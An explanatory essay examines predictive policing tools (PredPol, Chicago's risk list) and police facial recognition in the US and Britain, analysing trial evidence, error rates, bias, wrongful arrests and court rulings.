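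In a 2016 article, Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed Oakland drug-crime data into PredPol's published algorithm. They found that it would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates (The Markup, 2021). When they added the crimes that extra patrols would discover, the forecasts moved further from the estimated true pattern of drug crime.

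PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This is a good answer to the Oakland simulation, but in giving it PredPol also conceded that biased records produce biased forecasts. Others objected that PredPol learns from crime reports rather than arrests. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data was a version of the police department's crime reports.

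PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles data and said that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This is a defence against the charge that the software made things worse, but the software could still have preserved an existing bias. Sankin and colleagues examined the company's actual forecasts and found that the software mostly avoided whiter neighbourhoods and targeted Black and Latino ones.

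### Did the place forecasts work?

Mohler and colleagues ran an early field trial of PredPol's algorithm in three Los Angeles police divisions from November 2011 to January 2013, moving from one division to the next with some overlap. Every day, the algorithm and a crime analyst each produced a map of squares where crime was likely, and a random draw decided which map officers got. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew there were two kinds. Over 510 test days, 4.2% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles fell inside the algorithm's squares on the days officers used them, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' squares. In two districts of Kent, in England, where nobody patrolled the squares, the algorithm's squares contained 9.8% of crimes in one district and 6.8% in the other, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's.

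It is much less certain that the forecasts reduced crime. The paper's main estimate is a 7.4% reduction, but this compares patrols in the algorithm's squares with no patrols, not with patrols guided by analysts. The researchers estimated it by relating each day's crime to the minutes officers spent in the squares. Those minutes were not randomised, because officers went when they had time between calls. High-crime days may therefore have left less time for patrols, which would produce the same pattern even if the patrols deterred nobody. On days when analysts guided the patrols, the estimated effect was about half as large and not statistically significant, but both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance.

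Because the days were assigned at random, a simpler test is to count the crimes on each kind of day. The Foothill division had 346 on its 62 algorithm days and 347 on its 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, so these counts don't show that the software was useless. But I think CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a university database of policing research, is too generous in rating the approach "effective". The trial is good evidence that the algorithm located crime better than the analysts did, but weak evidence that it prevented more. As the paper discloses, five of its seven authors were founders or advisers of PredPol. The other two worked for the police forces in the trial.

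Shreveport, Louisiana, tested its own forecasting model in 2012. Three districts got maps of blocks where the model predicted property crime, and three got ordinary maps of recent crime. Both groups had overtime money for special operations. RAND evaluated the experiment and found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts.

The test covered only six districts, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The commanders also never held the monthly meetings that were supposed to keep their tactics uniform. In two of the forecast districts, property crime fell 35% relative to the comparison districts during the first four months, when officers worked the most hours. The difference disappeared as the hours fell. RAND warned against drawing conclusions about the cause from so little data, but extra police work could explain the drop at least as well as the maps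 do.

Both trials also raise doubts about how much a forecast adds to a map of where crime usually happens. Shreveport's analysts needed to run the model only monthly because the predicted hot spots changed so little. In one Los Angeles division, 62% of the squares the algorithm flagged were still flagged 30 days later.

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 forecasts that Geolitica made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, under 0.5%, matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that the reporters used only locations that officers had not visited. If a patrol arrives and no crime happens, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol deterred the offender. Of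 the police departments the reporters approached, only Plainfield's supplied enough patrol data for this check.

A precision below 0.5% should be compared with how well a human analyst does at the same task. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, on the 117 days when officers were using the analyst's map, the algorithm chose about 4,680 squares and correctly predicted 46 crimes, or about 1%. On the days when officers were using the algorithm's map, the analyst chose about as many squares and correctly predicted 20 crimes, or 0.4%. Predicting a burglary on one block during one shift is so hard that software can be wrong 99 times in 100 and still do better than the person it replaces. That may be good enough for choosing where to send a patrol car, but it gives an officer no reason to suspect someone who happens to be in a chosen square.

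### Chicago's list of people

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) is a RAND evaluation of the 2013 pilot of Chicago's Strategic Subject List. A model of who had been arrested with whom identified 426 people as being at the highest risk of gun violence, and district commanders decided what to do about them. Compared with a statistically matched group, people on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings.

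The study found no sign that the list protected anyone. The scores could still have been better than chance, because the comparison group was meant to resemble the people on the list. According to Fortune (2016), Hollywood blamed the implementation more than the idea, and said the programme got lost among the department's other initiatives. But even a well-run programme would face a base-rate problem. Saunders and colleagues note that someone at "very high risk" of homicide might have a risk of 1% a year. If the police visit 100 such people, there will be no homicide to prevent that year in about 99 of the cases.

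City officials presented the list partly as a way to connect people with social services. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, learned he was on it when an officer visited him unannounced and warned him not to commit further crimes. The Inspector General's advisory found that people who received such a visit could face harsher charges if police later arrested them. District commanders may also have used the scores to select people for an enhanced prosecution programme, and from March 2015 officers mentioned scores in arrest reports.

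The people who were supposed to apply judgement to the scores often didn't understand them. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed 16.3% as members. The only training material for commanders described version 3 and was out of date by version 5. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, regardless of what happened to the people scored. They also counted arrests that had ended in acquittal or without charges.

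When RAND published its results for version 1, the department announced that it was already using version 5. This may have been a fair reply, but neither RAND nor the department had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

### Why cities bought the software, and where it stands now

The software was promoted as a way to prevent more crime without adding officers. Mohler and colleagues pointed to shrinking police budgets and projected that, compared with no patrols, patrols guided by their algorithm would save Los Angeles $17.3 million a year and patrols guided by analysts would save $8.2 million. Chicago wanted to reduce gun violence and had $3.8 million in federal grants to develop its models.

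Independent evidence came late. RAND's study of Chicago's pilot appeared four years after the city started using risk scores. The Markup published the first independent analysis of PredPol's actual forecasts in its *Prediction* series in 2021, a decade after the Los Angeles trial began. The analysis was possible only because someone had left the forecasts on an unsecured server.

Chicago and Los Angeles seem to have ended their programmes more because of money than because of this evidence. Chicago's grant ran out in September 2019, and the police department shut the programme down on November 1. It had made no plan to pay for the models and had never obtained the algorithm from the university team. The Inspector General sent recommendations after the shutdown. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in April 2020, and its police chief cited budget pressure from the pandemic. A year earlier, the police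 department's inspector general had been unable to determine whether the software reduced crime.

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, but SoundThinking, best known for gunshot detectors, took on Geolitica's engineers and patents and sells its own patrol-planning software. Amnesty International reported in 2025 that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used software to forecast crime by place or person.

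Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. It generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will occur, so software like PredPol could remain legal.

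How much the ban covers will depend largely on the word "solely". Chicago's directives described the score as one of several factors in deciding whom to visit, and a European police force could say the same of its software. A court would then have to decide whether the officer's judgement had added anything to the score. Testing cannot make a prohibited score legal, because the ban applies however well a system performs.

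## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition searches in the United States

When police have a picture of a suspect they can't name after a crime, they can use facial recognition software to look for similar faces in a database of photographs. Under many police policies, the result is an investigative lead, which may start an inquiry but cannot by itself justify an arrest. In several of the cases below, officers arrested an innocent person anyway, and work or bank records later cleared the suspect. Officers could have requested those records before the arrest.

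### From a picture to an arrest

An officer uploads a still from a security camera, and the software compares it with the photos in a database. It converts each face into a list of numbers, calculates a similarity score from how close two lists are, and returns the closest faces as a ranked list of candidates. A dark or blurred still contains less detail to compare. The culprit's photo may not be in the database, in which case every candidate is innocent.

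In 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after facial recognition software owned by the Michigan State Police misidentified him as a shoplifting suspect.

An officer then has to interpret the list, and the scores can mislead. In November 2023 a man allegedly tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, came up in a search of the surveillance images. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports his allegation that the images were poor and that the software rated him "a 93% match".

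A 93% similarity score measures how alike two faces appear, not the probability that they belong to the same person, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Innocence Project argued in a brief covered in Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. It therefore doesn't mean a 7% chance of error. The probability also depends on how many other people look as similar. Suppose one innocent person in a million would score 93% or more against the suspect's picture. In a database of 20 million people, about 20 innocent people would reach that score. Even if the culprit is also in the database, each of the 21 has only about a 5% chance of being him, before any other evidence. Florida's system is on that scale. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that it contains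 tens of millions of mugshots and driving licence photos, and that more than 260 agencies had access at its peak in 2021.

The officer may next arrange a photo line-up, in which a witness looks at the suspect's photo among photos of other people, known as fillers. The line-up relies on the same resemblance as the search, so it is not an independent check. The software picked the suspect out of millions because he looks like the person on camera. Even if he is innocent, he probably looks more like the culprit than the fillers do, so an honest witness may well choose him.

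The strength of a line-up identification depends on how much more likely witnesses are to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. Suppose they pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If police found the suspect in a way unrelated to his looks, witnesses might pick him 10% of the time when he is innocent, so an identification multiplies the odds of guilt by 6. If police found him through a face search, witnesses might pick him 50% of the time when he is innocent, so an identification multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Starting from the 5% chance above, the probability of guilt would rise to about 23% in the first case and about 6% in the second. These percentages are illustrative, but a line-up is always weaker evidence when the search has already found someone who closely resembles the culprit.

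Detroit police ran petrol station video of a carjacking through facial recognition and put an old photo of Porcha Woodruff in a line-up. The victim picked her, and police arrested her in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. White's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* reports that she spent 10 hours in jail. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, has defended another arrest by pointing out that the victim chose Jalil Richardson from a line-up. Richardson says he spent more than 50 days in jail for a car theft. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he produced time sheets showing that he had been at work in North Carolina.

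To get an arrest warrant, an officer must convince a judge that there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person named committed the crime. The judge relies on what the officer chooses to include in the application. Dillon alleges that the lead investigator left out important evidence in his favour. He also alleges that the investigator never considered a report that the suspect was a regular customer, which would be unlikely for someone who lived 300 miles away. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024 and held him overnight. Prosecutors dropped the case weeks later.

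Dillon sued in June 2026. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida system, replied that it trains officers to treat results as leads and "never 'matches'". It said that only an officer who ignored this training could be liable. The Jacksonville Beach police declined to comment.

An officer can still notice signs of a false match when making an arrest. In September 2023 a camera system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several forms of identification, including a valid Nevada driving licence with his photo and a different name from the banned man's. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer, Richard Jager, called his supervisor, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could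 confirm his identity. Jager suggested that Killinger might have conspired with someone at the state's motor vehicle department.

The officer showed extreme automation bias by inventing a conspiracy rather than doubting the alert. Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened and that the alert had needed corroboration. The casino has settled with Killinger, and his lawyers have asked the judge to hold the city liable without a jury trial. Court records show that a Reno detective concluded the arrest was wrongful and was ordered not to write a report saying so.

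### Angela Lipps

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Elizabethton, Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo. A West Fargo police investigator ran the face on one of the fake cards through Clearview AI, a commercial program that searches photos gathered from the internet. It returned a photo from Lipps's social media as a potential lead, according to the complaint described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

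That image was a poor choice because the photo on a fake card may not show the person carrying it. If it showed someone else, even a perfect search would have led police to the wrong woman. Fargo's detectives missed this problem. In FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, their then chief, Dave Zibolski, said they had "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance photos of the thief.

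West Fargo police had the same lead. According to Attack of the Fanboy's summary of a Fox News report, Lipps alleges that they declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the lead, and that one of their captains called facial recognition "close to a last-ditch effort".

Fargo detective Lucas Heck sought a warrant. According to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, he reportedly wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle, and nobody from his department contacted her before the arrest. Lipps alleges that she and the suspect differed in build, features and tattoos. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* reports that she also claims no bank witness had identified her and no records connected her to the thefts.

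US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was babysitting a neighbour's children. She has written that she then spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail. The authorities there held her partly because of the face match and partly to resolve alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated conduct. In North Dakota she faced eight felony charges and a $100,000 bond that she couldn't pay.

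Her lawyer then produced bank records supporting her claim that she was in Tennessee during the thefts. The detective, the prosecutors and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges while the investigation continued, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. She left jail on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest. She says that by then she had lost her home, car and belongings.

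Fargo police changed their position within days of the case becoming a local controversy. In March 2026 Zibolski at first denied that his department had made mistakes, and said of Lipps that police did not know "what, if any, her level of involvement is" (WDAY Radio, *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*). On 24 March he apologised and admitted errors (MPR News, 2026). He also said that other people had come to the department's attention after it submitted the surveillance photos (KVRR, *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*).

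Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million on 15 September 2026, alleging false arrest, malicious prosecution and inadequate training and supervision. In their answer, summarised in Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the defendants deny breaking the law. They also deny that Heck presented the lead as a positive identification or did no further investigation. They say investigators used other methods alongside facial recognition, that they acted in good faith, and that any fault lies with Lipps or with parties the city doesn't control. They have asked the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent Lipps from bringing the same claims again, as Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December.

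Much may depend on what those other methods were. If Heck only compared photos himself, his check had the same weakness as a line-up, because a person selected by software for resembling a suspect will often look like the suspect to a detective too. The city does concede that its police had no written policy on facial recognition and no in-house training. Yet West Fargo's police say they had received "numerous requests" from Fargo to use their system. A department can act on a product's results without buying, testing or understanding the product if a neighbouring department runs the searches.

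### What laboratory tests leave out

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, runs extensive public tests of facial recognition software that developers submit. For database searches, it measures two kinds of error. A miss is when the search fails to find a person who is in the database. A false positive is when the person isn't in the database and the search returns somebody else.

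Biometric Update, a trade publication, uses these tests to dispute the claim, in the ACLU and Innocence Project brief, that different algorithms may return "very different measures of similarity". It replies that only relatively inaccurate algorithms produce results very different from those of the best ones. This is a reasonable defence of the best products, but a detective can't use it to judge how far to trust a particular search.

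A laboratory error rate applies to one algorithm, one kind of photo, one database size and one threshold (the lowest score that counts as a match), and police may change all four. A grainy still taken from above may blur the small differences between similar faces that a sharp, front-facing portrait preserves, so an error rate measured on portraits may not predict the error rate for such stills.

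Searching a larger database makes a false match more likely, even when the photos are good. If an algorithm wrongly matches two strangers once in 10 million comparisons, a search of 100,000 strangers' photos produces a false match about 1% of the time, while a search of 20 million produces at least one about 86% of the time. A larger database also tends to contain a closer lookalike, which makes the error harder for an officer or witness to spot.

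Some searches have no threshold. If an officer sets the software to return the 20 closest faces, it will return 20 faces however poor the resemblance. When the culprit isn't in the database, every face returned is a false positive. This may be acceptable if the officer treats the list as a set of people to rule out, but it is dangerous if the officer assumes the top candidate is the culprit.

The Reno lawsuit has produced conflicting figures from actual use. The casino's security director testified that the system's false-positive rate was around 10%. A former security guard swore that it was closer to 50%, and that he received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%. The guard was describing the share of alerts that were wrong, and the director probably was too, because a false-positive rate of 10% in the strict sense would mean that the system flagged one in ten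 innocent visitors, far more than staff could handle. If so, the system's precision was about 90% by the director's estimate and 50% by the guard's. A log of every alert and what staff found when they checked it would settle the disagreement.

NIST tests only the software. The chance that police arrest the wrong person also depends on the image they choose, the officer who reads the list of possible matches, the witness and the judge. Even if the algorithm is mature, a police search is not a mature system unless someone has measured how often the whole process ends with the wrong suspect.

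### Sixteen known cases and no error rate

Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, had counted at least 16 known wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches by September 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy. The ACLU had counted at least 15 in June. Most people in the known cases are Black, according to Biometric Update's report on Killinger, who is white.

Nobody can turn this count into an error rate, because the total number of searches is unknown. New York's police alone used facial recognition in 22,000 cases between 2017 and 2019 and kept the details confidential, according to Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics*. Dividing 16 by 22,000 (0.07%) would not give a valid error rate, because it compares known errors across the whole country and many years with three years of use in one city.

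The number of errors is unknown too. An error is counted only if the suspect shows that police had the wrong person and someone discovers that software was involved. A person who pleads guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail will probably never be counted. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU says that police sometimes deliberately avoid making notes about their use of AI.

Killinger's lawsuit shows how incomplete the count could be. He alleges that Reno officers made thousands of unlawful arrests based on facial recognition matches. An arrest can be unlawful for lack of corroboration even if officers caught the right person, so he isn't alleging thousands of mistaken identities. But if there were 2,000 such arrests and only 1% were of the wrong person, Reno alone would have had 20 cases, more than the known total nationwide.

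### The case for searching

Facial recognition may be the only way to start an investigation when a detective has a clear picture of a robber but no name. In 2024, someone robbed Blake Story and shot him dead while he was walking in Cleveland, Ohio. Police used Clearview AI to identify a suspect, Qeyeon Tolbert, and later charged him with murder. If Tolbert is guilty, the software helped police find the right person, as its supporters hope it will.

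The police may nevertheless have damaged their own case by relying on the match to get a search warrant. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that Judge Richard McMonagle threw out evidence for this reason. He compared the match to information from an anonymous informant, which is not enough by itself for probable cause. The comparison suits the technology well, since police can follow up anonymous tips to help solve crimes without arresting whoever the caller names. The dispute went to an appeal court.

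The argument for trying the searches is much stronger than the evidence on how many crimes they solve. New York's 22,000 cases show that detectives find the tool useful enough to keep using, but not how often it found the culprit. To measure the benefit, a police force would need to publish how many searches led to a correct identification, and how many of those suspects detectives would have found without the tool.

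Police leaders tend to blame officers rather than the tool. Detroit's chief, James White, attributed Woodruff's arrest to investigative lapses, not faulty technology, in Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023). He was partly right, because a careful officer could have prevented every arrest described here. But his defence makes the tool's safety depend on careful officers, and neither Reno nor Fargo had a policy on the technology their officers were using.

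### New rules and a ruling in Kentucky

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 to settle his lawsuit, and it has changed its practice in response to his case and Woodruff's. Its police no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a photo line-up that came from a facial recognition search. The second rule matters more because it prevents officers from using one resemblance to confirm another. They need evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face, such as phone records that place him at the scene.

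Fargo's new rules focus on who runs the search. Detectives must go through their unit commanders, who track every submission, and they may use only state or federal systems, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). These rules would have stopped detectives from using West Fargo's search. But a state system can also return a lookalike, so commanders will still have to require other evidence.

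Limits on police use of facial recognition can also be easy to evade through another agency. New York's police may search only arrest and parole photos, but a detective investigating a protest at Columbia University got a fire marshal to run a Clearview search for him. The search led police to Zuhdi Ahmed, a student, through pictures of his high school formal and graduation. A judge found that the detective's actions clearly violated police policy, and dismissed the case.

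On 6 November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, ruled that the Constitution requires police to heed the warning that a match is only a lead. The case, *Osorio v. Kilmer*, began in August 2024, when a man tried to cash an allegedly fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a clear image of him through facial recognition, which returned a mugshot of Alain Vizcay Osorio and a Facebook profile under another name. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that Kilmer swore he had found the mugshot using "investigative tools" and that the two men matched, without mentioning facial recognition. Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025, and he spent about two weeks in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May after he showed that he had been working in Nebraska.

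Meredith held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures, forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He compared trusting the software without question to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, whether a passer-by is guilty, though he conceded that the software is probably more reliable.

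Kilmer's department had a policy that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation, and Meredith treated this policy as notice to Kilmer. Meredith also found good reason to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he identified Osorio. He therefore refused at this stage to grant Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law.

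At this stage the judge had to assume that Osorio's factual claims were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Later evidence could show that he did more to check the match, and he could still receive immunity. Other federal courts may find the reasoning persuasive, but a trial judge's decision doesn't bind them.

It also leaves open what counts as corroboration. In August 2025 a federal judge in Michigan, Judith Levy, called Woodruff's arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit against the officer who prepared the warrant. The victim had picked Woodruff from a line-up, and Levy held that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause. Detroit's current rules would forbid an arrest based on that identification. In a city without such rules, a detective could still use software to find a lookalike, show that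 person's photo to a witness and present the result to a judge as corroboration.

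## Live facial recognition in British policing

Live facial recognition searches a passing crowd for people on a police list, whereas detectives in the American cases had a picture of a culprit and searched for a name. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) first tried it at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it operationally since 2020, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software only in 2023. The early results were poor and the recent ones are far better, so the case is relevant to the view that police can improve an immature system by using it.

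### From a passing face to an alert

According to the Metropolitan Police, officers usually park a van with cameras at a spot agreed in advance. The software scores each passing face against every photograph on a watchlist. If a score reaches the threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop the person. The Met compiles each watchlist less than 24 hours before a deployment and deletes it afterwards, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*.

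Raising the threshold reduces false positives, so fewer innocent people get stopped, but it also makes the system miss more people on the list. Suppose 100,000 people walk past, 50 of whom are on the list. At a low threshold the system might spot 45 of them, miss 5 and wrongly flag 100 other people, a precision of 31%. At a higher threshold it might spot 35, miss 15 and wrongly flag 2 other people, a precision of 95%.

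The threshold also affects how unequal the errors are. If the software tends to give two Black strangers a higher score than two white strangers, a low threshold will produce more false positives among Black passers-by. A high enough threshold eliminates nearly all false positives in both groups, and therefore most of the gap, even though the software is no better at telling Black faces apart.

Longer watchlists produce more false positives, just as larger databases do. According to Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition*, Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, has complained that nearly every list the police use is larger than the one before.

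### Trials on the public

The Met used the technology ten times in the first three years, twice at the Carnival, according to The Register (2019). Two University of Essex researchers, Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, observed the last six trials, which ran from June 2018 to February 2019 in Soho, Romford and a shopping centre in Stratford. Their review, *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), verified only 8 of 42 matches as correct. If the other 34 were all wrong, the precision was 19%. With so few matches, the true precision is uncertain, but it was probably no higher than about a third.

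The Met attacked these findings, Tony Thompson reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (2019). He wrote that the force had commissioned the review, but the University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019) describes it as independently funded.

The Metropolitan Police called these deployments trials, but officers stopped members of the public because of the alerts. The Met could have measured the same errors by putting volunteers on the watchlist, sending them through the crowd and stopping nobody else. It also lacked clear legal authority. In a statement published by the Greater London Authority during the trials, police acknowledged that there was "currently no specific legal framework" for the technology. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would hold the Met's use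 unlawful.

### What the Court of Appeal decided in *Bridges*

In 2020, the Court of Appeal reached the same conclusion about South Wales Police. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, believed the force had scanned his face at least twice, once at a protest against the arms trade. He lost at first but won on three grounds on appeal, as Ball (2026) recounts in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*.

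One ground was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows the police to interfere with private life only in accordance with the law. The court held that the interference was unlawful because the force's policy didn't sufficiently limit where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist.

The court also held that the force had breached its equality duty, which requires British public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. The force had too few safeguards against potential bias in the software. This is close to a legal rule against premature deployment, because the force was in breach whether or not the software was actually biased.

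But the court also accepted that a force's own policy could in principle provide a sufficient legal basis. Police could therefore rewrite their policies and continue using live facial recognition without waiting for Parliament to pass a law.

### Ten false alerts in three million faces

The NPL tested the software in 2023, seven years after the first Carnival trial. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the NPL's assessments showed strong results for algorithms from Idemia and from NEC, which supplies the Met. Those results would not cover other companies' products, such as the Corsight algorithm that Essex Police chose. Essex Police paused its cameras in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, then revised its procedures and said it was confident it could resume.

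The Met's latest annual figures, for September 2024 to September 2025, show more than three million faces scanned and 10 false alerts, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) reports 2,077 alerts in 203 deployments, which led to 962 arrests.

If all the other alerts were correct, the precision was 2,067 out of 2,077, or 99.5%. The system wrongly flagged about 10 in 3 million passers-by, a false-positive rate of 0.0003%. Both figures rely on the Met's own count of its errors, but the precision is far higher than the 19% in the Essex review. Better software, a stricter threshold or watchlists with more people likely to pass the cameras could each explain some of the improvement.

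The Met publicises its false-positive rate of 0.0003%, but because so few passers-by are on the watchlist, this rate can be tiny even when every alert is wrong. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations between February and July 2026 and got one alert, which was false. Their false-positive rate was at most 0.0002%, lower than the Met's, but their precision was zero. One alert is too few to estimate the system's long-run precision, but the trial cost more than £320,000 and its only alert did not lead to an arrest.

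Results also vary widely between places:

| Operation | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | about 3,100 |
| Hampshire, 20 deployments over a year | 406,001 | 26 | about 15,600 |
| Suffolk, three operations in August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | about 20,600 |
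| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | no arrests |

The Hampshire and Suffolk figures come from Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Two of Suffolk's four arrests came during a deployment that produced no alerts, so they can hardly be attributed to the software. Forces choose their locations and watchlists differently, but the pattern is a warning for a national rollout, because a larger share of alerts will be wrong where fewer people on the watchlist walk past. At the Met's false-positive rate, half the alerts would be wrong in a town where the system correctly identified one listed person per 300,000 passers-by.

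None of these figures measures how many people on the lists walked past undetected. The railway cameras may have found nobody because nobody on the list came by, or because they missed everyone who did. A force could find out by adding volunteers' photos to the list, having the volunteers walk past the cameras, and counting how many the system flags.

Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts involved Black people. The Met says the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. The sample is very small, but whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If the share was 30%, chance alone would produce eight or more out of 10 about once in 600 times, and if it was half, about once in 18 times. The imbalance therefore looks hard to attribute to chance unless Black people made up nearly half of those scanned.

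A higher rate of false matches among Black people would not prove that the algorithm is biased. If a watchlist includes many Black men, a Black man walking past has more chances to resemble someone on it, even if the software is equally accurate for every group. He faces the same extra risk of being stopped whether the watchlist or the software is the cause, but changing the software would not fix a problem caused by the watchlist.

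A false alert can do harm even if it doesn't lead to an arrest. In February 2024, Shaun Thompson was leaving London Bridge station after a shift with a charity that works against knife crime when officers told him he was a wanted man. According to Ball, when he asked what he was wanted for, they replied, "that's what we're here to find out". The system had confused him with his brother, who was wanted for a serious assault on Thompson. Officers held him for about half an hour and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson says his bank cards and passport didn't convince them. A stricter threshold might not have helped much, because brothers can look so alike. The officers were supposed to catch the software's error, but they made Thompson prove who he was.

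### The older system for stored photographs

British police also run the kind of search that led to the American arrests, known in Britain as retrospective facial recognition. They compare images from security cameras, phones and video doorbells with a national database of custody photographs more than 25,000 times a month, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026). This system has attracted less controversy than the vans, but the evidence against it is stronger.

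In late 2025, NPL testing found that an older algorithm, made by Cognitec, had error rates that differed between demographic groups. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has since raised concerns about such differences in the national database's algorithm. In November 2026 the Home Office announced in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that it had independently tested a new algorithm "without bias", which forces can adopt from 2027. A test can't prove that an algorithm has no bias, only that any difference between groups was too small for the test to detect. At 25,000 searches a month, police will have run about 300,000 in the year after the new algorithm was tested in December 2025.

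In January 2026 Hampshire police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. A search by Thames Valley Police had linked him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he says he had never visited. Officers handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police says its officers made their own visual assessment before the arrest, the same weak check that failed in the American cases. It has also admitted to him in writing that bias in the technology may have led to the arrest. Choudhury is claiming damages from both forces.

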